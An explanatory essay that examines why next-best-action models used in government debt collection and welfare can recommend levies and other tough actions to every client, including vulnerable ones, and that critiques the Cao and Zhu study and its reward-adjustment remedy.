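# When a model recommends the toughest action to every client: effectiveness ranking, service rules and vulnerable people

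## Software that recommends an action for each client

A next-best-action model is software that scores each action an organisation could take towards a particular client and recommends the one with the highest score. A bank might use one to choose its next message to a customer, or a hospital to choose a patient's next treatment. In government, the method suits work such as collecting debts or getting unemployed people into jobs, where officials deal with the same people or businesses over months and have several actions to choose from. Agencies often call these people and businesses clients or customers, although few of them chose to deal with the agency.

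The actions range from mild ones, such as a text message reminder, to tough ones, which take money or support from a client without consent. A levy, for example, orders a debtor's bank, employer or customer to hand over money that would otherwise go to the debtor. A benefit sanction cuts the payments of somebody who has broken a condition for receiving them. Tough actions are most dangerous for vulnerable clients, whose health, income or circumstances make serious harm likely.

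### From a text message to a levy

Suppose a small Australian building company falls behind on its tax and owes $26,797. That was the average for the 1.3 million small businesses with collectable tax debt in 2024–25, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Australian Taxation Office Management of Small Business Collectable Debt* (2026). The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) starts with text messages and letters. If the company's director responds, the ATO assesses the company's finances and encourages a payment plan if the company can pay. If nobody responds, the ATO can take firmer measures. It can send the director a penalty notice, which can make a director personally liable for some of a company's taxes. It can disclose larger business debts to credit bureaus. It can also send a garnishee notice, the Australian name for a levy, to the company's bank or to a customer who is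 about to pay an invoice. The ATO can then go further and take court action.

Small businesses had 17.0 million debt-collection contacts with the ATO in 2024–25. The Australian National Audit Office counted 85,078 of these, or 0.5%, as garnishees, debt disclosures and legal or pre-legal steps. These tougher actions have grown in number but shrunk as a share of contacts since 2018–19, when they made up 1.2% of 4.1 million, or roughly 49,000. Their use is limited because they take a lot of staff time, and the ATO passes only a small proportion of the taxpayers it identifies for firmer treatment to staff who can act. Staff time doesn't limit a model's recommendations in the same way, so it can recommend a levy for a million debtors as easily as for one.

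Tax collection in the UK escalates in much the same way. HMRC (2025), the UK tax authority, describes sending letters before the deadline to people with a history of late payment, then sending reminders, then offering payment plans called Time to Pay. Private collection agencies may phone or write to people and agree these plans on HMRC's behalf. One of the toughest steps is Direct Recovery of Debt, a power to take money from the bank accounts of people who can pay but refuse to engage. HMRC had resumed using it on a trial basis by November 2025 and planned a broader rollout for April 2026.

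Unemployment benefit systems also have a range of responses, from mild to severe. A jobseeker on Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, agrees to a list of tasks in return for her money, including regular appointments with a work coach. If she misses an appointment, the coach can telephone her, accept her reason and book another. The coach can also shorten the list because she has been ill, or point her towards training. The most severe response is to refer the missed appointment to a decision maker, who imposes a sanction if she had no good reason for missing it. The sanction reduces her payment until she does what the coach asked, and usually for a set period afterwards.

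A lot depends on whether anyone finds out why a client missed an appointment. A union report covered in Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming ‘vulnerable’ claimants* (2026) blamed understaffing at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Universal Credit, for inappropriate sanctions on vulnerable claimants. The union has its own reasons to press for more staff, but its complaint concerns human decisions, so it would be a mistake to compare software with an idealised jobcentre where every coach has time to ask.

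### Predicting, selecting and recommending

Software can be used at several points in these cases, and public discussion tends to lump them together. It can predict risk, such as how likely a debt is to go unpaid or a benefit claim to contain a mistake, though a risk score alone has no effect on the client. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reports that Nevada has spent about $1 million on a food assistance system that gives potential errors a risk score.

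Case selection uses such scores to decide whose file an official opens. Nevada's caseworkers start with the cases most likely to contain mistakes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that most of the AI the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses for tax compliance and fraud detection produces a risk score or a recommendation to audit or investigate, and an official then decides whether to go ahead.

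In November 2026, DWP was running a live test of a model that helps choose Universal Credit claims for a Targeted Case Review. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes the review as a check on whether a person receives the right amount, which may find an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department said staff will make all decisions, and that researchers warned the model could disadvantage some claimants.

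An earlier DWP system for detecting fraud in requests for advance payments discriminated against older people, people with disabilities and people of certain nationalities, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. A month before the news of the test, a written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) stated that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The two statements are compatible only because of the word "directly". A review can uncover fraud, so a model that chooses claims for review also influences who is eventually investigated.

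Selection can therefore do harm, especially where an agency treats a flagged case as proven. Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years, as Blake recounts. A later state review of 22,000 fraud determinations found no fraud in 93% of them. But a selection model doesn't recommend what the agency should do to a person after opening their file.

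A risk score cannot replace a recommendation about which action to take. Two debtors might each have a 90% chance of not paying, but one has money and ignores letters, while the other has lost a job and has nothing in the bank. A levy would probably recover the first debt but very little of the second, so the sensible action differs even though the risk is the same. This is a fair reason to use next-best-action models, which are meant to distinguish between such clients, and it makes it more surprising when one recommends the same action for everyone.

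### What the model maximises, and what it may choose from

A model compares actions by a number called the reward. *Personalized next-best action recommendation with multi-party interaction learning for automated decision-making* (Cao and Zhu, 2022) defines the reward as a measure of how effective an action is on a client, using government debt collection as its working case. An action earns a high reward in that case if it is likely to bring in more of the debt, or bring it in faster. The agency decides what the reward counts. If it counts only money, a levy that recovers half a debt scores the same whether or not it causes the debtor to miss a rent payment.

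The candidate action set is the list of actions the model may choose from for a given client at a given time. With these two pieces the method fits on one line. Write C for what the agency knows about the client, including past actions and the client's responses to them, and A for the candidate action set. Write r(C, a) for the reward that the model predicts if the agency takes action a. Then:

recommended action = the a in A with the largest r(C, a)

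Suppose the model predicts that a letter to a certain debtor would recover 15% of the debt, a payment plan 30% and a levy 55%. The model recommends the levy. If the levy were not among the candidate actions, it would recommend the payment plan.

A reward differs from a treatment effect, which is the difference an action makes compared with another action or with none. If a debtor would have paid 80% of a bill without a letter and pays 85% after receiving one, the letter's treatment effect is five percentage points, but the case record shows 85% recovered. The distinction matters because many people pay with little pressure. By HMRC's figures, around 45% of UK tax debt clears within a month of falling due, and HMRC's *Proposals to tackle lower value tax debts* reports that the majority clears within the first few months, as people respond to direct communications. Whatever HMRC sent in those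 months will look effective. Measuring how much of the money it brought in requires comparing those debtors with similar ones who received something else.

A model's decision policy is its rule for turning facts about a client into an action. Here, that means applying the line above to every client in turn. Officials use "policy" to mean service rules, which are the laws, guidelines and procedures that govern what an agency may do to a client and when. Examples include HMRC's restriction of Direct Recovery of Debt to people who can pay but refuse to engage, and the safeguards it describes for vulnerable customers. A decision policy is derived from data and a reward, and it will contain a service rule only if somebody adds one.

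An agency can build its service rules into the set of candidate actions. Cao and Zhu define this set as containing only actions that satisfy the agency's policy constraints, and a New York State tax-collection system removes forbidden actions before its model selects one. Such a rule is easy to write down but harder to apply when it depends on something the agency's database does not record, such as whether a debtor stopped opening letters because of an illness.

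Agencies without such models mostly rely on action rules that experienced staff write by hand. Cao and Zhu consider these rules ad hoc and poorly suited to large-scale work, with too many needless interventions and too many missed ones. They may well be right, but they also say that the people who write the rules weigh service policies and client circumstances along with the agency's goals. An agency that replaces hand-written rules with a ranking by reward loses that weighing and has to restore it some other way.

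### What agencies have made public

It is not publicly known how many agencies use next-best-action models. The ATO comes close, but it selects taxpayers for a particular part of the ladder. The Australian National Audit Office found that the ATO uses machine-learning models, risk triggers and business rules to decide which debts to pursue, and that it identifies taxpayers for firmer and stronger measures. The auditors also found that the ATO stopped monitoring its models in June 2025, and that tests during retraining that year showed their performance had declined. The models lacked up-to-date data because the ATO had paused tough actions during the pandemic. The ATO also lists payment reminders, the bottom rung of the ladder, among its uses of AI.

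In Britain, HMRC has begun using data from credit reference agencies to divide debtors into groups and tailor its collection activity to each group. Either a model that ranks actions or an analyst using a spreadsheet could do this. An undated case study by Capgemini, an IT supplier, describes a "decision engine" called ADEPT that fits HMRC's collection strategies to each debtor's behaviour and risk profile. The case study is weak evidence because it is a supplier's advertisement, and the engine it describes could equally apply hand-written rules to risk groups.

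Official enthusiasm is easier to document. The Government Debt Management Function's *Government Debt Management Strategy 2026-2030* (2026) covers about 8,000 public servants who recover over £100 billion a year. It promises predictive technology, wider use of AI and more tailored recovery, but does not name a model. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026) lists the use of AI "to keep child maintenance payments flowing" among the Department for Work and Pensions' experiments, which could mean anything from forecasting late payments to recommending enforcement.

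The American record is the most detailed, which makes its gaps easy to see. The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025. It could withhold 65 of them from public reporting because they were sensitive or were exempt research projects. GAO also found tools missing from the internal list, including several that IRS officials said were meant to help build criminal cases. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* reported that a search of the public inventory for "collections" and "enforcement" returned nothing, although the Treasury Secretary had told Congress that AI would "enhance collections". Because the IRS could withhold more than half of its uses, the empty search result is weak evidence that it does not use AI to choose collection actions.

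Tough actions often recover more money than gentle ones, and recover it faster. A model that ranks actions by money recovered can therefore rank a levy first for client after client, and it recommends the levy to all of them unless the agency restricts the actions it can choose from or counts harm in the reward. That includes people whom the agency's service rules may protect from a levy, such as a debtor in hospital who never opened the letters or a family whose bank account holds next week's food money. Cao and Zhu encountered this problem while building a model for an Australian government agency. Training on the agency's records led the model to recommend "tough actions at all times for all clients", and most such recommendations broke the agency's service rules.

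## The Australian debt-collection study that reported the problem

Cao and Zhu, two researchers at the University of Technology Sydney, tested their model on an Australian government agency's debt-collection records from 2012 to 2017. They describe it only as a major agency and cite privacy for withholding the details. They wrote the paper mainly to present a new neural network, and they report the finding about tough actions in two sentences while discussing what made the network hard to train. The finding is fairly believable, because researchers promoting a method have little reason to invent a fault in it. But Cao and Zhu do not say how often the fault occurred, either before or after they tried to correct it.

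### Ten actions and their rewards

The records cover 61,361 clients and 111,514 debt transactions, each of which appears to be one use of one collection action. The agency chose ten actions for the study. Cao and Zhu label them A1 to A10 without describing them, so readers can't tell whether A9 is a phone call or a levy, or which actions count as tough. The records give each client's demographic details, the size and age of the debt, the agency's past actions and the client's response to each. They also list the actions open to the agency and the restrictions on using them. Cao and Zhu ran their experiments on the agency's own machines, and the agency let no data leave, so other researchers cannot easily check the results.

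The agency's debt collectors set the rewards, on a scale that went up to 1, and Cao and Zhu mention no deduction for harm to the debtor. The collectors rated actions for the debtor population as a whole, not for individual debtors. That is an odd basis for a personalised model, since a single score per action would produce the same ranking for everybody. But the rewards varied between uses of the same action, so each action can't have had just one score, and Cao and Zhu don't explain why the rewards varied.

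| Action | Uses | Average reward | Uses with a reward of 0.5 or more | Published "high-reward" figure | Actual share of uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1,225 | 0.065 | 29 | 2.42% | 2.4% |
| A2 | 390 | 0.132 | 41 | 11.75% | 10.5% |
| A3 | 13,592 | 0.125 | 952 | 7.53% | 7.0% |
| A4 | 1,020 | 0.229 | 220 | 27.50% | 21.6% |
| A5 | 1,384 | 0.057 | 44 | 3.28% | 3.2% |
| A6 | 62,263 | 0.223 | 12,790 | 25.85% | 20.5% |
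| A7 | 15,403 | 0.186 | 2,313 | 17.67% | 15.0% |
| A8 | 3,289 | 0.097 | 205 | 6.65% | 6.2% |
| A9 | 904 | 0.311 | 261 | 40.59% | 28.9% |
| A10 | 12,044 | 0.159 | 1,291 | 12.01% | 10.7% |

The last two columns differ because of a mistake. Cao and Zhu calculated the "high-reward proportion" by dividing the number of high-reward uses by the number of low-reward uses, when they should have divided by all uses. A9 earned a high reward 261 times and a low one 643 times, which gives the published 40.59% by their method but 28.9% as a share of all 904 uses. The mistake doesn't change the order of the actions, but it makes the most effective one look a good deal more reliable than it was.

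### From a client's history to a recommendation

A debtor might ignore a text message, phone the agency after a letter and then miss a payment. The model processes these events in order and keeps two lists of numbers, one summarising the agency's actions and the other the debtor's responses. At each event, it calculates how much of each old summary to keep and how much the agency's latest action should affect the summary of responses. Cao and Zhu call this a coupled recurrent network. It is recurrent because it repeats the same calculation at each event, and coupled because one summary feeds into the other. The model then combines the result with features that debt experts designed into a single list of numbers describing the debtor.

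Another network predicts the reward from this description and one candidate action, and the model uses the predicted rewards to rank the actions. An agency can ask for the top few actions instead of only the first.

Training adjusts the model to bring its predictions as close as possible to the rewards the collectors gave in past cases. Those cases include only the actions the agency took, so the model has to estimate from other debtors' cases what a different action would have recovered.

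New debtors have no history, so the model starts from details such as client type, address and industry, on the assumption that similar clients behave similarly. It probably relies heavily on this assumption, because 111,514 uses across 61,361 clients average fewer than two per client. Cao and Zhu also report that half of the clients had sequences of more than four actions, which would require at least 153,000 uses. Perhaps the sequences include actions outside the chosen ten, but they don't say so.

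### Four imbalances in the data

Cao and Zhu found that the records were lopsided in four ways, and they adjusted the training for each.

The agency used some actions far more than others, which the researchers call action imbalance. A6 accounts for 56% of all uses and appears 160 times as often as A2, so a model learns a lot about A6 and very little about A2. To compensate, the researchers weight each case in proportion to exp(1/f), where f is the frequency of the action. They don't define frequency, and the effect of the weighting depends on the definition. If f is the number of uses over the five years, A2 gets about 0.3% more weight than A6, which is practically no correction. If f is the share of all uses, A2 gets almost all the weight and the other nine actions get almost none. Counting uses within small batches of training data would give a correction between these two.

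Client interaction imbalance means that a small group of clients accounts for a large share of the interactions, while most clients have short histories. Cao and Zhu therefore pick clients for training with a probability proportional to exp(length of history). A client with ten past events is about 150 times as likely to be picked as one with five. Since a debtor who pays after one letter has a short history, this correction trains the model mainly on people who did not pay quickly. The agency probably also used most of its tough actions on these people.

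The rewards are also imbalanced. About 84% of uses earned a reward below 0.5, and Cao and Zhu suggest that most rewards may be zero. A model can be right most of the time on such data by predicting roughly zero for every action, which makes the ranking useless. Their correction multiplies the model's error on each case by tanh(reward + 0.1), a function that rises steeply at first and levels off at 1. This gives errors a weight of 0.10 when the reward is 0 and 0.80 when it is 1, so an error on a complete success counts eight times as much as an equal error on a complete failure.

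The weighting could push the model towards tough actions. Suppose a levy earns a reward of 1 from three debtors in ten and 0 from the other seven, the model can't tell in advance which three, and a payment plan earns 0.3 from everybody. Both actions average 0.3. If training minimises the squared error, the weighting raises the levy's predicted reward to about 0.77 and leaves the payment plan's at 0.3, so the model recommends the levy for all ten debtors. Cao and Zhu do not report whether their tough actions had all-or-nothing rewards like this, but A9 has both the highest average reward and the widest spread.

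The problem that produces tough recommendations for everyone is one which the study's authors call action effectiveness imbalance. A few very strong actions, usually tough ones, "always generate a high reward", so the model keeps selecting them. "Always" is too strong for the published figures, since even A9 earned a high reward in fewer than three uses out of ten. But an action only needs a higher predicted reward than the alternatives to rank first, and A9's average is well above the 0.229 for A4, the runner-up.

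Debt-collection data can also favour gentler treatment. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *When Less Is More?*, trained a model on microloans, whose collectors usually follow a strict sequence of harsh actions, such as telling a borrower's social contacts about the debt. Their model cut the frequency of harsh actions by 49% when they optimised each instalment separately and by 60% when they optimised the whole loan. The lenders may have been harsher than they needed to be to get paid. For some borrowers, however, the original, more intense approach still worked better. A model that maximises recovery can therefore be gentler than the people it replaces, but only where gentler treatment is more profitable.

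### A remedy that penalises lateness

To stop the model from always choosing the strongest actions, Cao and Zhu change the rewards in the training data:

adjusted reward = reward / t²

Here t is the time step at which the agency took the action. For example, a levy that earned a reward of 1.0 at step 4, after three milder actions, has an adjusted reward of 1.0 divided by 4 squared, or 0.0625. The reward for a letter that earned 0.2 at step 1 stays at 0.2, because 1 squared is 1. The letter's adjusted reward is therefore about three times the levy's.

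The formula penalises lateness and takes no account of how tough an action is. A levy that earned 1.0 at step 1 keeps its full reward, which is five times the letter's. At step 2, the same levy would have an adjusted reward of 0.25, still more than the letter's. The penalty applies equally to gentle actions, so a payment plan that earned 0.6 at step 4 drops to 0.0375. An agency has good reason to want its money early, but collecting early is a different goal from treating clients with restraint.

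The remedy can still reduce tough recommendations because agencies usually start with reminders and escalate later. Most letters in the records were therefore probably sent at step 1, and most levies probably came at later steps. Dividing by t² then lowers the average adjusted reward of levies much more than that of letters. A model trained on few examples of early levies may predict a low reward for levies at every step.

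This effect depends on the model not learning too precisely how rewards depend on the time step. When the model compares actions for a particular debtor, all of them would happen at the same step. At step 4, the formula reduces a levy's reward from 1.0 to 0.0625 and a letter's from 0.2 to 0.0125, so the levy's is still five times as large. A model that had learned the time dependence exactly would therefore rank the actions just as it did before the remedy. The network processes events in sequence, so it has enough information to learn at least some of that dependence.

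The penalty, which divides the reward by t², also fits badly with rules that make agencies try milder measures first. A levy on a debtor who has ignored three warnings loses nearly all of its reward, while a levy on a debtor who has had no warning loses none. The penalty also doesn't offset the extra weight that tanh(reward + 0.1) gives to successes, because the division changes nothing at step 1. In their microloan data, Yang and colleagues got the best overall results from a strategy that used very few actions early and harsher ones late, when the penalty cuts the reward most.

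### What the results measure

Cao and Zhu randomly assigned 70% of the data to training, 10% to tuning and 20% to testing. They compared two versions of their model, one with all four corrections and one with none, with nine other neural networks. The best of the nine was wide-and-deep, a recommendation model from Google.

The study's main measure is reward lift. The researchers took the 10% of cases with the highest predicted rewards, averaged the rewards that collectors had given those cases, and compared the result with the agency's hand-written rules. Precision lift measures how much better a model was than the rules at picking out high-reward cases.

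| Measure | With corrections | Without corrections | Wide-and-deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward lift, weighted by uses | 2.56 | 2.19 | 2.11 |
| Reward lift, all actions equal | 3.46 | 2.50 | 2.20 |
| Precision lift, weighted by uses | 2.58 | 2.65 | 2.51 |
| Precision lift, all actions equal | 3.38 | 3.28 | 2.94 |
| Mean squared error, weighted by uses | Not reported | 0.0777 | 0.0803 |

Lift compares a model's most promising tenth of cases with a broader average, so a lift of 2.56 does not mean that the agency would collect 2.56 times as much money. Any model with some predictive skill should score above 1. The weakest rivals scored about 1, roughly what picking cases at random would give. Cao and Zhu had a figure for the share of debt that the recommendations would recover compared with the agency's rules, but they say privacy prevented them from publishing it.

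The lifts are also little help in working out which actions the model recommends. The overall lift of 2.56 is an average of ten lifts, one per action, weighted by how often the agency had used each action. The layout of the results suggests that each lift compares only cases that received the same action. If so, a model could recommend A9 to every client and still score well, as long as it could distinguish successful from unsuccessful uses of each action.

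Some of the largest lifts are based on very few cases. The corrected model's lift for A5 is 6.8, but A5 earned a high reward only 44 times in five years, so a test set with a fifth of the data would contain about nine of those cases. A5's lift inflates the averages that count all actions equally. Cao and Zhu also applied the four corrections together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement from 2.19 to 2.56 came from dividing by t², or whether that step helped at all. The corrections slightly reduced the model's precision when weighted by uses.

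The error figures suggest that the model learned little about individual clients. Guessing A9's average reward every time would have given a mean squared error of about 0.126, judging by the spread of A9's rewards. The uncorrected model's error for A9 was 0.108, about 15% lower. For the other actions the reduction was also less than a fifth, and for A1 there was none. When predictions barely differ between clients who receive the same action, the ranking depends mostly on each action's average reward, which is the same for every client. Cao and Zhu omit the corrected model from their error table, although its errors would show how far the corrections distorted the predictions.

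All these figures come from a backtest, in which Cao and Zhu tested the model on old cases where the agency had already chosen the action. Collectors presumably had reasons for their choices that the database did not always record. If they tended to issue levies when they knew a debtor had money, levies would look more effective in the records than they would be if used on everyone else.

Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *JUBILEE*, measured this sort of error with a simulator of a million loans, where they could calculate the true value of any decision policy. In some runs, hidden factors, such as a borrower's difficulty in paying, influenced both the lender's choice of action and the chance of recovery. Estimates from the lender's records then undervalued a policy of visiting every debtor by about a fifth, and by 44% when the hidden factors were strongest. Most of the estimation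 methods had no detectable error when the hidden factors did not influence the choice of action. The size of the error doesn't apply to Australia, because the simulator's settings are not based on a real set of loans, and the error in the Australian records could easily be in the opposite direction. Prado and colleagues avoided the large error by using only decisions the simulated lender had made at random, but their estimates were then about three times less precise.

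Cao and Zhu describe no correction for how collectors chose their actions. Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026) make one in *Next Best Action*, a more recent paper about a model that decides which riders of the ride-hailing company Lyft should get a discount coupon each week. They estimate how likely each rider was to receive a coupon under the company's past practice and give more weight to the unlikely cases. They acknowledge that this fails if the data leave out something that influenced both the choice and the result. Their method can also build eligibility rules and limits on each action into the calculation, so the model doesn't have to learn them from rewards. When they removed the limit on the coupon budget, the model gave coupons to riders at every stage, from the most loyal to the long-lapsed. A model can recommend a pleasant action to everyone in much the same way as a tough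 one, though an unnecessary coupon costs the rider nothing.

The Australian agency also piloted the model on some of its debtors, applying the recommended actions that had a predicted reward above 0.5. Cao and Zhu do not report how many debtors took part or which version of the model the agency used. The version matters because no original reward was higher than 1, so after division by t² no reward at step 2 or later can exceed 0.25. The corrected model's predictions would therefore almost never have passed the threshold after the first step, unless somebody had rescaled them. The agency may well have piloted the uncorrected version, which Cao and Zhu describe as prone to recommending tough actions to everyone.

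### How a restricted model could break the rules

Cao and Zhu report that the model's tough recommendations "mostly violate government service policies and constraints". This is also puzzling because the candidate action set is supposed to exclude anything the rules forbid.

Perhaps the researchers noticed the problem when the model was scoring all ten actions, and only later restricted its choice. In that case, an action mask, which removes forbidden actions before the model chooses, would have been enough to stop those violations. Dividing rewards by t² would only have affected the choice among allowed actions.

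Alternatively, the candidate set may have covered only rules that a computer could check, such as a minimum debt for a certain action. The broken rules might have concerned things the database did not record, such as whether a client was ill or unable to pay for food. In that case, the adjusted reward was the main protection left for vulnerable clients, and it contains no information about illness or food.

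The rules could also have applied to the agency's conduct as a whole. Each levy might be lawful by itself even if service policy forbids the agency from routinely responding to debt with levies. Checking the candidate set one client at a time would not catch a breach of that policy.

Cao and Zhu say the actions in their results satisfy the policy constraints, which is weak evidence that they restricted the model's choice at a later stage. They don't report how often each version recommended a tough action or how many of those recommendations broke a rule, the two numbers needed to settle the question. They also report nothing about what happened to the debtors in the pilot, including how much they paid and whether they could afford it.

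## Why ranking by effectiveness gives everyone the same tough action

A model can predict correctly how much each client will pay and still recommend a levy to all of them. To see how, assume for now that its predictions are right, and split each predicted reward into two parts:

r(C, a) = m(a) + d(C, a)

Here m(a) is the average reward from action a across all clients, and d(C, a) is how far client C departs from that average. The levy's gain over a payment plan for client C is then:

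gain = [m(levy) − m(plan)] + [d(C, levy) − d(C, plan)]

The first bracket is the levy's average lead over the plan, which is the same for every client. The second varies from client to client. The model recommends the plan to a client only if the second bracket is negative and larger in size than the lead. If no client departs that far from the average, the model recommends a levy to everybody.

### Four debtors and one recommendation

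Suppose a model predicts what share of each debt three actions would recover. Client D is ill and lives on benefits.

| Client | Letter | Payment plan | Levy | Levy's gain over the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

The levy ranks first for all four clients. Its lead over the plan averages about 0.21 and is only 0.06 smaller for B and C, the clients least suited to a levy.

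The predictions still differ between clients, and a letter recovers ten times as much from B as from D. But most of this variation comes from how much each client would pay whatever the agency did, which cancels out when the model compares two actions for the same client. D's poverty doesn't prevent a levy recommendation, because although a levy recovers less from D than from anyone else, so do the letter and the plan.

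Ranking by treatment effect instead of recovered share wouldn't help either. It subtracts the same amount, what D would have paid anyway, from all three predictions, so their order doesn't change.

A shortage of staff could even make things worse for D. If the agency could issue only two levies and used them where they would increase payments the most, it would choose A and D. A levy would increase D's payments more than B's, because D pays little voluntarily while B would pay more than half the debt under a plan.

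Real agencies have far more than four clients, and some of them will be unusual. If the gains in a large population followed a bell curve with the same average and spread as in the table, the plan would rank first for about one client in 200. If the spread were as large as the average lead, it would rank first for about one in six.

The Australian debt-collection figures allow a rough check on whether real clients vary this much. Cao and Zhu found that A9, the most effective action, led the runner-up, A4, by 0.082 on average. If their uncorrected model was well calibrated, its errors imply that its predictions varied between clients with a standard deviation of about 0.135 for A9 and 0.147 for A4. Both are larger than the lead. If the two sets of predictions were unrelated, A9 would beat A4 for only about two clients in three. For A9 to win for 95% of clients, the correlation between the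 two sets would have to be about 0.94.

A correlation that high is plausible, because clients with money tend to pay after most actions, while clients without money tend not to pay after any. But this condition is hard to meet, so A9's average lead may not fully explain why the model recommended tough actions to everyone.

### Models shrink the differences they are unsure of

Part of the explanation may lie in how models handle uncertainty. If a dozen debtors in one postcode happen to do well on payment plans, that could easily be luck. Designers therefore use regularisation, which pulls estimated differences between clients towards the average unless the data strongly support them. A simple version is:

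estimated gain for a group = w × (gain measured in the group) + (1 − w) × (average gain)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and is small for a group with few cases. Suppose a levy recovers 0.21 more than a plan on average, but 0.10 less from people who are ill. If w is 0.3, the estimated gain for ill people is 0.3 × (−0.10) + 0.7 × 0.21, or about 0.12, so the model recommends the levy. It would recommend the plan only if w were at least 0.68. Shrinking usually makes a model more accurate overall, but here its remaining mistakes favour the levy, because the levy recovers more on average.

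Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Overlap-Adaptive Regularization for Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation*, work on the same problem in medicine. They note that strong enough regularisation makes a model estimate the same effect for every patient. Their method regularises most where overlap is low. Overlap is the condition that every kind of client received every action often enough for a model to estimate its effect. In one version, the strength of regularisation is proportional to 1/(4p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the chance that this kind of patient receives the treatment. This expression is 0 when p is 50%, 1.8 when it is 10% and 24 when it is 1%.

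In simulations, this method estimated effects more accurately at low overlap than uniform shrinking did. Melnychuk and colleagues also defend it on practical grounds. When doctors treat nearly all patients of one kind the same way, they may already know what works, so the model can focus on patients for whom the choice is open. This defence works if doctors keep treating the first kind of patient as before, but it fails if an agency lets the model choose for everyone. An ill debtor whom collectors would almost never have levied then gets a prediction based on the levy's average effect.

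That average may give ill debtors very little weight. *Estimating Treatment Effects Under Bounded Heterogeneity* (2025) shows that under ridge regression, a common form of shrinking, each person's weight in the average effect is proportional to p(1 − p)/(p(1 − p) + λ), where p is the person's chance of a levy and λ is the strength of the shrinking. If λ is 0.05, somebody with a 1% chance of a levy counts about a fifth as much as somebody with a 50% chance. A model can therefore pull its estimate for ill people towards an average that mostly describes healthier people.

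Sometimes an action's effect varies little from person to person. Knaus, Lechner and Strittmatter (2018), in *Heterogeneous Employment Effects of Job Search Programmes*, looked for differences in how 85,198 unemployed people in Switzerland responded to short courses on applying for jobs. Their model was given 1,268 variables, including combinations of characteristics, and used a form of regularisation that can drop variables. The effects differed substantially between people only in the first six months, when the course reduced employment for most participants but less so for those with poor job prospects. A model that ranked actions by employment after those six months would have little basis for treating these people differently.

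### German jobseekers and the most effective programme

Goller, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Active labor market policies for the long-term unemployed*, simulated what happens when a model assigns people to whichever programme works best. They used records of 302,626 people, most of them long-term unemployed, who were receiving means-tested benefits in Germany at the end of 2009. Job training taught participants to choose suitable vacancies and write applications. A programme for reducing impediments aimed to improve participants' skills and employability. Placement services, run by private companies, tried to find participants a job or vocational training.

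None of these is a tough action, so the simulation is evidence about how ranking concentrates recommendations but not about what tough actions do to people.

The reward was the number of days a person spent in regular employment over the next three years. Placement services had the largest average effect, adding 45 days for men and 54 for women. The other two programmes added 35 to 36 days for men and 26 to 37 for women. Goller and colleagues estimated how these effects varied between individuals, then reassigned 10,000 randomly chosen people in several ways.

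| Assignment | Job training | Reducing impediments | Placement services | No programme | Average days employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' choices | 7.2% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 83.8% | 171 |
| Highest predicted reward for each person | 10.2% | 22.8% | 66.9% | 0.1% | 222 |
| Simple rule with four groups | 0% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 0% | 217 |
| Simple rule, total places limited | 0% | 0% | 16.3% | 83.8% | 176 |

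When places were unlimited, assignment by individual predictions put two-thirds of people in placement services and left almost nobody without any action. Most people therefore got the same action, but far from everyone. This may be because placement services had only a small average lead over job training among men, at 8.8 days compared with 28.5 for women. The estimated individual effects of placement services had a standard deviation of 22 days for men and 27 for women, so individual differences could often outweigh the lead for men.

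The simple rule grouped people by their answers to two questions and assigned each group to one programme. It produced about 90% of the gain from the individual predictions. Most of the benefit therefore came from putting nearly everybody on a programme, usually the one with the best average, and little came from matching programmes to people. The remaining 10% may be partly overstated, because the individual effects had average standard errors of 16 to 25 days, about as large as the differences between people, and the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high.

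The last row of the table shows a rule that could fill roughly as many places in total as the job centres offered, divided between programmes in any way. The rule assigned every place to placement services. When Goller and colleagues also fixed the number of places on each programme, the best assignment they found raised average employment from 171 days to 178. They had no data on what the programmes cost, so the reward subtracted nothing for sending somebody to one.

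Some populations vary enough for tailoring to help. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, estimate how much better the best tailored decision policy would do than a simple baseline. They reanalysed an experiment with job assistance in Jordan and found that tailoring the assistance improved employment among Syrian refugees. In the table of four debtors, the gain over levying everyone is zero, because a levy is already the best choice for each client. An agency could run a similar test before buying a personalised model, to find out whether the model would be likely to recommend different actions to different clients.

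### Levies go to people with money to seize

We have assumed so far that the predictions are right. In debt collection, they may well overstate how much a levy would recover from a typical client, because collectors choose whom to levy.

Before New York State's tax department adopted a model, for example, its staff telephoned a debtor, filed a warrant if the debt remained unresolved, and then issued a levy or garnished wages if a source of money was available (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012, *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State*). A diagram of the process includes a step for finding such a source. The records of an agency that works like this will show levies mainly on people who had money the agency could take.

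Suppose an agency has issued 1,000 levies. In 900 cases, collectors knew the client had money, and the levies recovered an average of 80% of the debt. The other 100 clients had no funds, and levies on them recovered 10%. The average in the records is therefore (900 × 80% + 100 × 10%) / 1,000, or 73%. But if half of all the agency's clients have no funds, levying everyone would recover only 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10%, or 45%. A payment plan that recovers 50% would be better. A model without data on who has money will compare 73% with 50% and recommend the levy to everyone.

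The levy would beat the plan only if at least 57% of clients had funds. An agency that knew which clients had funds could recover more than it would by using either action on everyone. If the plan's 0.50 is an average of 0.70 from clients with funds and 0.30 from those without, levying the first group and offering plans to the second would recover 0.55. The collectors were already doing something like this, and the model undoes it by attributing the results of their choices to the levy itself.

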